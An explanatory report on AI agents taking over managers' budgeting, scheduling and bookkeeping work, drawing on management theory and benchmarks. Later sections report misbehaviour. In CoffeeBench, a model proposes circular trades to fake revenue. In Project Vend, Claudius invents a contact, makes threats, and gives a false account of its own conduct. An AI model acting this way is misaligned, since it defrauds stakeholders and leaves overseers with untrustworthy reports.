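# AI automation of budgeting, scheduling and routine operations: effects on managers and accountability

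## What is the routine part of a manager's job, and what does accountability mean?

Managers spend much of their working week on recurring tasks such as drafting the budget, scheduling shifts, reordering stock and approving invoices. Computers have helped with this work since the 1950s, and companies are now handing it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is given a goal and tools (email, a payment card, a database) and takes many steps towards the goal without anyone dictating each one.

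Executives tend to describe the result as a better division of labour. *AI is already taking over managers' busywork* (Nolan, 2025) reports what several of them expected at the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco in December 2025. Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at an Amazon AI laboratory, described agents as "universal teammates" that would do digital chores and let managers concentrate on strategy. Aashna Kircher of Workday said the manager would become a coach and a director of teamwork, which in theory had always been the job. Toby Roberts of Zillow, the American property-listings company, thought that managers freed from daily detail could run larger teams, which would widen their span of control (the number of people who report to one manager).

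The speakers' combined claim is that AI takes the administrative tasks while people keep strategy, relationships and responsibility. It predicts both what machines can do and how firms will use the hours saved, and it assumes that the same people stay responsible after AI takes over the work. The speakers were describing hopes, and some had a commercial interest in them. Estrada (2025) disclosed in *When AI takes the tasks, managers take the relationships* that the panel was hosted by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. Not everyone on stage expected this division of work to succeed on its own. Kircher wanted companies to train managers in judgement and hold them accountable for it. Kate Niederhoffer of the coaching firm BetterUp warned that employees think less of managers who leave praise and feedback to software. Meanwhile, some companies, including Amazon, were cutting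 whole layers of management.

### A chain of 40 shops

A hypothetical retail chain with 40 shops illustrates these tasks. Each shop has a store manager and 15 staff. Five area managers oversee eight shops each and report to an operations director. A finance director at head office controls spending.

Budgeting starts in the autumn. The finance director takes last year's sales and costs for each shop, adjusts for expected changes such as a rent review or a higher minimum wage, and gives each shop a budget for wages, stock and repairs. Every month after that, somebody compares each shop's spending with its budget and asks about the differences, which accountants call variance analysis.

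Each week, a store manager estimates how busy each hour will be, works out how many people the shop needs, and assigns shifts within the limits of contracts, holidays, legal rest periods and the wage budget. If a chain has 40 shops with 15 staff each, and everyone works five shifts, that makes 75 shifts a shop and 3,000 across the chain every week. Managers also have to revise the schedule when people call in sick.

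Most of the remaining work is routine operations: ordering stock, checking deliveries, paying suppliers, marking down food near its date, handling refunds and getting the freezer repaired. These jobs depend on one another. If a sales forecast is too low, the manager puts too few staff on the rota and orders too little stock for the same week, leaving the shop with empty shelves and nobody free to fill them.

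### Which of these decisions are routine?

Management scholars still use the distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions drawn by Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, in his 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision* (quoted in Gorry and Morton, 1971, *A Framework for Management Information Systems*). A decision is programmed, or routine, to the extent that it recurs and people have worked out a definite procedure for it. A decision is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, hard to pin down, or so important that it deserves special treatment. Simon meant these as the two ends of a scale, and most real decisions fall somewhere between them.

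Reordering washing powder is about as programmed as a decision gets. The standard rule, the economic order quantity, balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of keeping stock:

Q = √(2DK / h)

Here Q is the number of boxes to order at a time, D the yearly demand, K the fixed cost of placing one order and h the cost of holding one box for a year. Suppose a shop sells 1,200 boxes a year, an order costs £6 to place, and a box costs £1 a year to store. Then Q is the square root of 14,400, which is 120. The shop orders ten times a year and spends £60 on placing orders and £60 on storage; any other order size costs more in total. A second rule determines when to order. If the shop sells four boxes a day and delivery takes five days, it should order when 20 are left, or a little earlier for safety. As long as demand, delivery times and costs are steady and known, neither decision requires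 judgement.

Deciding whether to buy a failing rival's six shops is far from routine. The chain may never have faced such a choice, nobody can say in advance which facts matter most, and a mistake could bankrupt the company.

The troublesome cases are decisions that look routine until something unusual happens. Suppose baby formula reaches its reorder point on the morning the supplier emails that one batch may be contaminated. The equation for Q still gives a number, but the chain now has to decide whether to clear the product from 40 shops, what to tell parents, and whether another supplier can deliver by the weekend. Simon divided decision-making into noticing that something calls for a decision ("intelligence", in the military sense), devising possible courses of action ("design") and picking one ("choice"). The reorder rule reduces noticing to one test, whether stock has fallen below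 a threshold. That test doesn't take the supplier's email into account, so a system that follows the rule perfectly will order more of the suspect formula.

Gorry and Morton used Simon's scale to sort business tasks, and their results don't fit well with how people now talk about "routine" management. They classed stock reordering, variance analysis and short-term sales forecasting as structured, their word for programmed. They put budget preparation on the unstructured side, because someone has to decide how much each item should grow and which new expenses to allow. They also put job-shop scheduling there, which assigns jobs to machines in a factory and for which they knew of no good automatic method. Making rotas for people is a different problem, and scheduling software has improved a lot since 1971. But a task that recurs every week, such as making a rota, can still need judgement each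 time.

They also expected the boundary to move. Stock reordering had once been the work of a well-paid middle manager whose skill affected profits, but by 1971 a formula did it better on average for standard items. They wrote that each such shift freed the manager for work "more suited to his skills". They did not expect the number of managers to fall, because ten more problems were waiting for every one solved.

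### Earlier versions of the promise

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in "Management in the 1980's", published in the *Harvard Business Review*, that information technology would thin out middle management and move decisions towards the top. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, list them among those who expected centralisation. About eight years after the forecast, Klahr and Leavitt found in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that computers had taken over many lower-level routine jobs but had barely affected top managers. Middle managers, they wrote, "have not been swept away". Leavitt did not withdraw the forecast, which was about the 1980s, and he and Klahr thought that more capable programs were only a few years off.

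In the 1980s, some observers believed the prediction was coming true. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites a 1988 estimate that information technology had already eliminated almost a third of American middle-management jobs, about two million, and a forecast by the management writer Peter Drucker that more than 60% would go within a decade. No decline of that size appears in the long-run figures. Gavett and Sawhney (2025) report in *What's the Future of Middle Management?* that middle managers' share of the American labour force rose from 9.2% in 1983 to 13% in 2022. The rise is strong evidence against the idea that automating managers' tasks must mean fewer managers, but it does not prove that computers left the job unchanged, since the work behind a title can change and firms can give out titles more freely. The pattern may not hold for language models,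 because the tools of those decades could take over only work that someone had first reduced to rules.

The best-known figure for how much of a manager's job is administrative comes from the consulting firm Accenture. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Redefine Management* (Kolbjørnsrud, Amico and Thomas, 2016) reported that managers at all levels spend more than half their time on "administrative coordination and control". It drew on a survey of 1,770 managers in 14 countries and interviews with 37 executives. The survey took place in August and September 2015 and covered first-line, middle and top managers, according to Accenture's *Managers and machines, unite!* (2016). The figure relies on managers' own reports of how they spend their time, and people are not very accurate about this. It also predates language models that could do any of this work.

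A bigger problem is that the category of administrative work includes more than routine tasks. Kolbjørnsrud and colleagues illustrate it with a store manager who must constantly rearrange shifts because staff fall ill, take holidays or suddenly leave. Much of that work consists of handling exceptions, such as deciding whom to ask for a favour, whose excuse to believe, or whether to run the shop one person short. "More than half" is the share of time spent on coordination and control, and the share of the job that follows a known procedure could be a good deal smaller. An executive at Accenture, which sponsored the survey, nevertheless said in a December 2015 press release that intelligent machines would free managers "to focus on more strategic tasks" (Accenture, 2015), almost exactly what the speakers in San Francisco said ten years later.

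### What an AI agent changes

The reorder rule is a fixed procedure that somebody wrote down, whereas an agent uses a language model to choose each step. The model receives a goal in ordinary words, such as "keep the 40 shops stocked and stay within the monthly budget", and a description of the tools it may use. It then produces a request, perhaps to look up yesterday's sales. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model produces the next request, such as one to compare two suppliers, send an email or place an order. This repeats until the model marks the task complete or something stops it.

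An agent can therefore respond to the email about contaminated formula as readily as to a low stock count. It may respond badly, but it does not need a rule for the case. Simon described a nonprogrammed decision as one where a system has no specific procedure and must fall back on whatever general intelligence it has. An agent does nearly everything this way. Gorry and Morton insisted that analysts model how a decision is made before they design a system to support it. A company that deploys an agent can skip this step and hand over a decision that nobody in the firm has managed to describe. Companies have already put agents in charge of real shops.

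What the person does is a better guide to how much freedom the software has than the word "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, records that one well-known scale reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, although most systems called agents are not fully autonomous. Engineers have graded automation at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats as the origin of the present schemes. Four degrees of human involvement are enough for a company.

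| Degree | What happens | The weekly rota |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides with advice | AI suggests; a person makes the decision | The store manager writes the rota with a forecast and a draft at hand |
| The person approves | AI proposes; nothing happens until a person agrees | The rota goes out once the store manager accepts it |
| The person monitors | AI acts; a person watches, samples or steps in afterwards | The rota goes out by itself; an area manager looks at a few each week |
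| The person is absent | AI acts; nobody routinely looks | The rota goes out, and managers hear of it only through complaints |

At the first three degrees, a person can still override the AI by changing or rejecting what it has recommended or done. The middle two correspond roughly to the "approver" and "observer" levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role. The agent asks the approver for agreement only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition the user set beforehand. Otherwise it carries on alone. The observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. If nobody reads the logs, the person is absent rather than monitoring, even though the software is the same.

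One agent can also work under several degrees of oversight. The chain might let it place orders below £500 without review, have an area manager check a sample of those up to £5,000, and require the operations director's approval for anything larger. A written rule that sets out who may decide what, up to what amount, and whom they must ask above that amount is called a delegation of authority. Firms had such rules for their employees long before they had agents.

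### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

People often use "accountable" to mean little more than conscientious. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and in 2007 he proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but the definition fits companies just as well because the actor and the forum can each be a person or an organisation.

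Suppose a shop overspends its March wage budget by £4,000 and the area manager asks why. The store manager explains that a burst pipe flooded the stockroom and she paid overtime to save the goods. The area manager can accept this, ask why she did not ring first, praise her, or put a warning on her file. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences makes this accountability, even if none follow. Without that possibility, she would only be passing on information. By the same test, a dashboard that shows every shop's spending provides transparency, which helps whoever judges the manager's explanation but cannot replace them. A payment card that refuses purchases above £500 is a form of control, because it limits spending without requiring anyone to justify it.

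Such relationships form a chain. The area manager who questions the store manager must answer to the operations director, who answers to the board. Auditors, inspectors and courts outside the firm can also ask questions. Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation, the person at the top, or each individual according to their part. In principle it can also hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets.

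Accountability is easy to confuse with three other things, and a hypothetical accident shows how they differ. An AI agent draws up a rota that has an employee close the shop late on Friday and open it early on Saturday, with less rest than the law requires. On Saturday he is exhausted and drops a crate on a customer's foot.

- **Cause** is a matter of what produced the injury: the rota, the tiredness, the crate. Software and burst pipes can cause harm as well as people can.
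- **Blame** is a moral judgement that someone acted wrongly. It usually depends on what the person knew and could have done. The employee may deserve none, and a director who had ignored earlier complaints about short rest may deserve a good deal.
- **Liability** is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. The company may well have to compensate the customer even if no one in it was at fault.
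- **Accountability** means that someone has to appear before the board, or an inspector, and explain how the rota came about and why nobody stopped it.

The four may not all fall on the same person. An insurer can settle the customer's claim within a week even if no one ever explains the rota, and a store manager can give a full and honest account of what happened and not be to blame for it.

An AI agent meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability. It can report what it ordered, give reasons and answer further questions, although its reasons may not match the process that produced the order. It is harder to make an agent face consequences, because the company can only rewrite its instructions or switch it off, as it would with a faulty till. A board that wants someone to answer for the rota will turn to a person, and what that person can explain depends on how involved they were.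 A store manager who approved the rota can be asked why she thought it acceptable, but one who never saw it can speak only about the arrangement that kept it from her, which she probably did not choose.

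## How well can AI draw up budgets and staff schedules?

Drawing up a staff schedule takes two calculations. A forecast estimates how many people each shift will need, and an optimisation finds the cheapest way to fill those shifts without breaking a contract or the law. Software did both long before language models existed. Budgeting also starts with a forecast, but much of the rest is negotiation over money, and the evidence on AI in budgeting is newer and more mixed.

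### Scheduling as a calculation

A hypothetical café has three four-hour shifts a day. The owner expects 40 customers in the morning, 80 at midday and 40 in the evening. One person can serve 40 customers a shift, so the midday shift needs two workers and the others need one each. Worker A costs £72 a shift and B costs £64, and each can work at most two shifts. C costs £60 but can work only one.

To put this in general form, let xᵢₛ be 1 if worker i works shift s and 0 if not. Let cᵢ be the worker's cost per shift, mᵢ the most shifts that worker can do, and dₛ the number of staff that shift s needs. The task is to minimise the total wage cost

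Σᵢ Σₛ cᵢxᵢₛ

while keeping to these rules:

- Σᵢ xᵢₛ ≥ dₛ for every shift, so that each shift has enough staff.
- Σₛ xᵢₛ ≤ mᵢ for every worker, so that nobody exceeds their maximum.
- xᵢₛ + xᵢₜ ≤ 1 wherever the law forbids one person to work both shift s and shift t, such as a late close followed by an early opening.

The café has four places to fill and, with such short shifts, no forbidden pairs. C is the cheapest and takes one place for £60, B takes two for £128, and A takes the last for £72, for a total of £260. No full schedule costs less, because B and C are already working as much as they can. B could work the morning and midday shifts, C midday, and A the evening. Four other rotas also cost £260. The formula ranks all five equally, though B may care a lot whether her two shifts run back to back or leave four unpaid hours in between.

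A shop with 15 staff and 21 shifts a week has 315 yes-or-no choices about who works which shift, and the number of possible combinations has 95 digits. Optimisation software, known as a solver, discards whole groups of rotas at once when it can show that none of them could be cheaper than the best one so far. If it runs to the end, it has proved that no cheaper rota satisfies the rules. A language model that writes a rota directly doesn't prove this, and it may break a rest rule without flagging it. It is probably more useful for turning a text message such as "no Thursdays until my exams finish" into a rule that the solver can apply.

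The proof that the £260 rota is optimal holds only for the numbers entered. If a street market brings 120 customers at midday, the café will need three people, and the rota will provide too few.

Now suppose B falls ill. Together, A and C can fill only three of the four places, so a solver will report that no schedule satisfies every rule, and somebody will have to decide which rule to relax.

| Response | Wage cost | What the café gives up |
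|---|---|---|
| Leave one place empty | £204 | Service: it closes for a shift, or one person handles midday alone |
| Give C a second shift | £264 | C's limit of one shift |
| Give A a third shift | £276 | A's limit of two shifts; A works 12 hours |

Software usually automates this by assigning a penalty to each broken rule. Let u be the penalty for an empty place and p the penalty for giving C a second shift, both in pounds. If the owner rules out a 12-hour day for A, the software compares 204 + u with 264 + p and calls C in if u is greater than 60 + p. With u at 100 and p at 20, C works. If p is 50 instead, the place stays empty. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the answer depends on how much the owner thinks C's limit matters, and that limit might be a mild preference, a childcare arrangement or a condition of a visa.

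Traci Chernoff of Legion Technologies, which sells workforce-management software, told Quartz in late 2025 that AI can adjust staffing in real time, though she added that access to such tools lagged behind managers' willingness to use them. The article gives no measurements. A useful test would compare wages, lost sales and last-minute changes at similar shops with and without the software, and count the corrections managers make by hand. Nobody seems to have published such a test for scheduling by AI agents.

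### Where a budget is calculation and where it is conflict

Over a year, a business such as the chain of 40 shops makes a forecast, allocates its budget, tracks variances, and reallocates money.

Forecasting is mostly calculation, and statistical software does it well. But the people who supply the inputs have a stake in the result. A store manager who expects head office to judge her against the sales forecast has an incentive to guess low.

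The conflicts emerge when money is allocated. Suppose the five area managers ask for £500,000 for repairs and refits, and the chain can afford £400,000. A program could rank the projects by expected return if everyone agreed on the returns, but the area manager who wants a refit also estimates what it will earn. A new roof for a leaking staff room may be the right thing to pay for even if it earns nothing. Someone with authority over all five areas has to reject some requests and explain why. Gorry and Morton classed budget preparation as unstructured because of choices like this.

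Tracking variances starts with arithmetic. Say a shop budgeted for 1,000 hours of work in March at £13 an hour, or £13,000, but paid for 1,100 hours at £13.50, or £14,850. The higher rate accounts for £550 of the £1,850 overspend (50p on each of 1,100 hours), and the extra hours account for £1,300 (100 hours at £13). Software can produce this split for every shop overnight. Finding out why the shop needed the extra hours takes a document or a phone call, and deciding whether the reason excuses the manager takes judgement.

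Reallocating money tends to reopen the argument. In July the chain might have £60,000 unspent in one area and three broken freezers in another. Moving the money takes a minute, but the area manager who was careful loses it to one who perhaps was not, and she will remember this when she writes her request next autumn.

### How accurate is AI bookkeeping?

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on budget tracking and the bookkeeping behind it. To close their books each month, businesses match their own records against bank statements and invoices, add costs that belong to the month but haven't yet been billed (accruals), and produce the accounts that managers compare with the budget. Companies already build agents for most of this work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system with separate agents for accruals, journal entries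 and reconciliation, and reports a 70% gain in speed for automated journal entries. That figure comes from the system's developers and doesn't measure whether the entries are correct.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) measured AI models' accuracy in ten simulated companies, each frozen at the end of a month. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, such as reconciling two ledgers or explaining why spending differed from budget, and planted contradictions in the files. A model had to find the right documents itself, about seven or eight per task. The experts broke each correct answer into an average of 14 points that another model could mark as right or wrong.

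In July 2026 the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56% of these points. On variance analysis, the part closest to budgeting, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 each scored about 57%. Models did worst on accruals and supporting schedules, where Fable 5 led with 51%. Each model tried every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right in at least one attempt, or more than 2.6% entirely right in all eight.

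Part of that gap arises because the chance of error compounds over many points. A model that got each of 14 points right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete fewer than half of its tasks without a mistake. Requiring every point to be right is fair for a set of accounts, because one wrong balance carries into the totals and into the following month.

Scores have since risen quickly. By November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. Mercor had cut the test to 100 tasks, so the new scores are not strictly comparable with the July ones, but that change alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 15 points in a few months. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* nevertheless concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books", because the best models still complete only a small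 share of tasks in full on the first try. Mercor sells training data to AI developers, so it has some interest in finding weaknesses, but the gap between partial and full marks is wide enough that this hardly matters.

Even journal entries with the correct account and amount can cite the wrong documents, as 52% of them did in *FinBalance* (2026), a test that uses synthetic documents. Instructions that stressed correct citation changed the rate by only 1.4 percentage points. These errors matter particularly for accountability, because an auditor who asks why the chain paid a £9,000 invoice needs the document behind the entry, even if the amount is correct.

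Errors also build up over time. Penrose, an AI research company in New York, tested AI models in 2025 on a year of real records from a software business. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month and then got worse. Those models are now old, and newer ones would presumably stay accurate for longer, but errors can still carry over because each month's books start from the previous month's closing balances.

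### Rules still do well against agents

Ordinary software might do the task better if it is this regular. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) tested this in November 2026 by planting errors in the tax records of invented Brazilian companies. It priced each missed error at the fine set by Brazilian law, weighted in some cases by the chance of an audit, and each false alarm at R$250 for an accountant's time.

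In the first experiment, a fixed set of rules lost an average of R$9,140 per company. Agents running on a Gemini model and a DeepSeek model lost R$12,331 and R$13,955, although the difference between Gemini and the rules was within the margin of error. The rules could not detect errors that required judgement, such as personal spending passed off as a business expense. The Gemini agent caught 58% of these. It also caught 58% of simple errors, such as duplicated entries, but the rules caught 93% of those. The agents could have run the same rules as a tool at any time. In about four out of ten runs, they used all 60 of their allowed actions without reporting anything. The agents accidentally had access to a file that revealed the types of planted error, so their real ability may have been lower.

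A later version with scanned documents used a stronger set of rules, which beat every agent. With clean scans, the rules lost R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. Poor scans narrowed the gap because the rules failed when the software could not read the page. The rules then lost R$4,937, compared with R$5,986 for the best agent. The cheapest arrangement of all came from a follow-up that Theodoro and Theodoro class as exploratory, in which a vision model transcribed each page and the rules did the checking.

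This comparison somewhat favours rules, because the planted errors came from a fixed list of types, unlike a real company's errors. Still, the result is what one would expect for the rota. Language models are good at reading messy material, but a fixed procedure can apply the same check 3,000 times without skipping one, so firms that ask an agent to do both give up reliability they already had.

### What happened in working accounting practices

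All of these scores come from tests. The best-known evidence from actual use is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who worked with a company that makes AI-based accounting software. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The software sorts transactions into categories, summarises contracts and flags anomalies, and attaches a confidence score to its suggestions. It is much more limited than an agent that closes the books by itself.

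MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that firms using the AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner than other firms, within about two weeks of the month's end. This helps with budgeting because a finance director who learns in mid-April that a shop overspent in March can still respond in April.

Accountants who used the AI also moved about 8.5% of their time, or 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week, from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. They supported 55% more clients a week, but CFO Brew (2025) reports that the number of different clients did not differ significantly, so they seem to have served much the same clients more often.

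Choi and Xie also report better quality, which they measure partly by a 12% increase in the detail of the general ledger, the company's main record of transactions. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting "payroll" into bonuses, benefits and meals. More detail makes a variance easier to trace, but it does not ensure that each item is in the right category. In the study, accountants tended to follow the software even when its confidence was low and it suggested diverging categories for a transaction. Experienced accountants stepped in more often in these cases, while junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestions.

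The firms in the field data had chosen to adopt the AI, and firms that adopt new software early may also be better organised, which could explain some of the 7.5-day gain. To address this, Choi and Xie registered an experiment that would assign about 300 accountants to work with or without AI. The survey is also narrower than its size suggests. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post, notes that almost all of the respondents used the partner company's software. The study doesn't cover allocation, but it is decent evidence that AI-assisted bookkeeping can speed up the monthly close in small firms. It is weaker evidence of how much of the gain the AI caused.

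### A simulated finance chief

Researchers have had to use simulations to study how AI allocates money over years. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, March 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, a simulator in which a language model acts as chief financial officer (CFO) of a consumer-lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Its income and spending fluctuate at random, while interest rates and growth follow a disguised period of real economic history that includes a recession.

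Each month the agent can make up to 20 requests for information. It can check the cash balance, review past records, study market conditions or order a cash-flow projection based on its own assumptions. It then takes one action:

- **Close the books.** The agent gets an exact picture of profits and obligations but can do nothing else that month.
- **Raise funds.** Borrowing succeeds more often but adds interest payments. Selling shares fails more often but costs nothing afterwards. Either way, a successful request brings in only 70% to 100% of the sum, between one and six months later.
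- **Wait.** The company carries on for another month.

If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. An agent that lasts all 132 months scores five times the final year's revenue plus the remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each information request. Because funding arrives after a delay, an agent that seeks it only when cash is short is usually too late.

| Who ran the finances | Runs that survived 132 months |
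|---|---|
| Two human finance professionals | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 3 8B | 20% each |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Mixtral 8x7B | 0% |

Han and colleagues put overall survival at 16%. That figure appears to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simple average of the eleven models' rates is 19%. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did far better than a model from the same family with 397 billion. Each rate is an average over about five runs, so 80% means four survivals and 20% means one. So few runs can show that size doesn't guarantee success, but they can't support a firm ranking.

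Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned. The two professionals built up more than $150 million in the early months and drew on it later. They closed the books in 94% of months and rarely asked for other information. GPT-5.4 gathered information in the first month, then waited 99% of the time until it ran out of money. The large Qwen model ordered forecast after forecast but never closed the books, so its projections relied on optimistic assumptions that it had not checked.

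The comparison may slightly overstate human performance. Two experts with the same lengths of experience as the human participants, over 8 and over 14 years, also checked the simulator for realism, and if they were the same people, they already knew the environment. A revised version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* extended the test to 23 models and four agent setups. The average survival rate was 15.4%, which doesn't show how the strongest models did.

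### Newer models do better, but not everywhere

Several of the original eleven models were already small or old in March, and other simulations have since tested much stronger ones. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models $1 million and a software start-up to run for 500 days, with three attempts each. Each model set prices and the budgets for advertising, development and support, and every week it had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Only three models finished their best attempt with more than the initial $1 million: Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million). GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in its other two attempts. A fixed policy that used no AI, kept prices constant and focused on a few customer groups made $15.8 million.

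By September the best models did much better than a fixed policy in a different simulation. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, placed eight companies in one market for 500 days with $500,000 each. GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $117,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000, and neither went bankrupt in 24 runs. The fixed policy lost an average of $47,000, which was better than five of the eight models did. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, had models run a coffee roaster for 90 days while trading with five other AI-run firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned about $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra $14,400. A rule-based roaster earned $3,200, which was more than three of the eight models earned.

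The strongest current models can therefore keep a simulated company solvent and profitable, which would have been hard to predict from EnterpriseArena alone. Their dependability is harder to judge because results vary so much between simulators. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in two of three runs in one simulator and in none of 24 in another. The fixed policies are also harder to beat than they sound, because Chen and colleagues searched through many versions of theirs and reported the best, whereas each agent had to work out the market as it went along. A real company can't try out many policies on the year ahead before choosing one.

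None of these simulations includes a dispute over a budget. EnterpriseArena has no board or department heads, which Han and colleagues list as a limitation. The start-up in CEO-Bench has development and support budgets, but nobody in charge of either to object when the agent cuts one. The benchmarks therefore don't show whether an agent that is good at deciding how much to spend is also good at telling the northern area manager that her roof has to wait.

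CoffeeBench does include pressure to hit a target, which real budgets create all the time. In a separate experiment, Sugiura and colleagues gave the two competing roasters the same revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record the sales as revenue. Auditors call these circular trades and treat them as a warning sign of fraud. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal when it ran the rival firm, but other models often accepted.

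## What happened when an AI was put in charge of a whole business?

Simulators leave out much of what goes wrong in a shop, such as customers who lie and assistants who turn up late. Since 2025, AI agents have also run a few real businesses with real money. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an American start-up that sets up businesses for AI agents to run. Andon Labs states in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its purpose is to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. It therefore has reason to publicise failures that an ordinary shopkeeper would keep quiet about.

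### A fridge in an office

The first of these shops was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the spring of 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of it and nicknamed the agent Claudius. Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and it dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It emailed requests for physical work to Andon Labs, whose staff filled the shelves. They also acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this.

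Claudius was good at finding suppliers. It quickly found two that sold a Dutch chocolate milk someone had asked for, and it started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. It also refused orders for sensitive items. But it lost money, mostly through mistakes that a new shop assistant would avoid. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the United States, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the drink was free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

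Claudius took its steepest loss on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for one made of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. A till that blocked any price below cost would have prevented this, much as fixed rules caught the simple bookkeeping errors that agents missed.

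Claudius also gave discounts to people who argued for them. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Memory was probably part of the problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the shop's full history was too long to fit. Claudius had to keep notes and look things up later, and an earlier decision had no effect on the next sale if Claudius didn't look it up.

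The oddest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually said that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting with security that never took place, and returned to normal work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The invented meeting matters for accountability because anyone who had asked Claudius to explain its conduct would have got a fluent but false answer.

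Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. Anthropic still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and instructions seemed likely to fix most of the failures.

### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes what happened when Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried those fixes. They moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

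Claudius also got a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved or rejected Claudius's financial requests. Anthropic compared the shop's generosity before and after Cash arrived.

| Item | Change under the AI chief executive |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests to go easy on a customer | Over 100 refused, about eight times as many approved |

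Cash thus approved roughly eight of every nine requests. The rise in refunds and credits also undid some of the saving on discounts, since a refund gives up an item's full price rather than part of it. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during this phase, but Anthropic suspects that this happened despite the chief executive. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The two ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A firm that plans to have one AI agent approve another's spending should probably worry more about shared blind spots than about the cost of the second agent.

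Anthropic gives more of the credit to a new requirement that Claudius research the price and delivery time of any new product a customer asked for before quoting either. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were realistic. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

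No one can tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the model, tools and instructions throughout and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Customer behavior also changed, as employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Even at the end, the business could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

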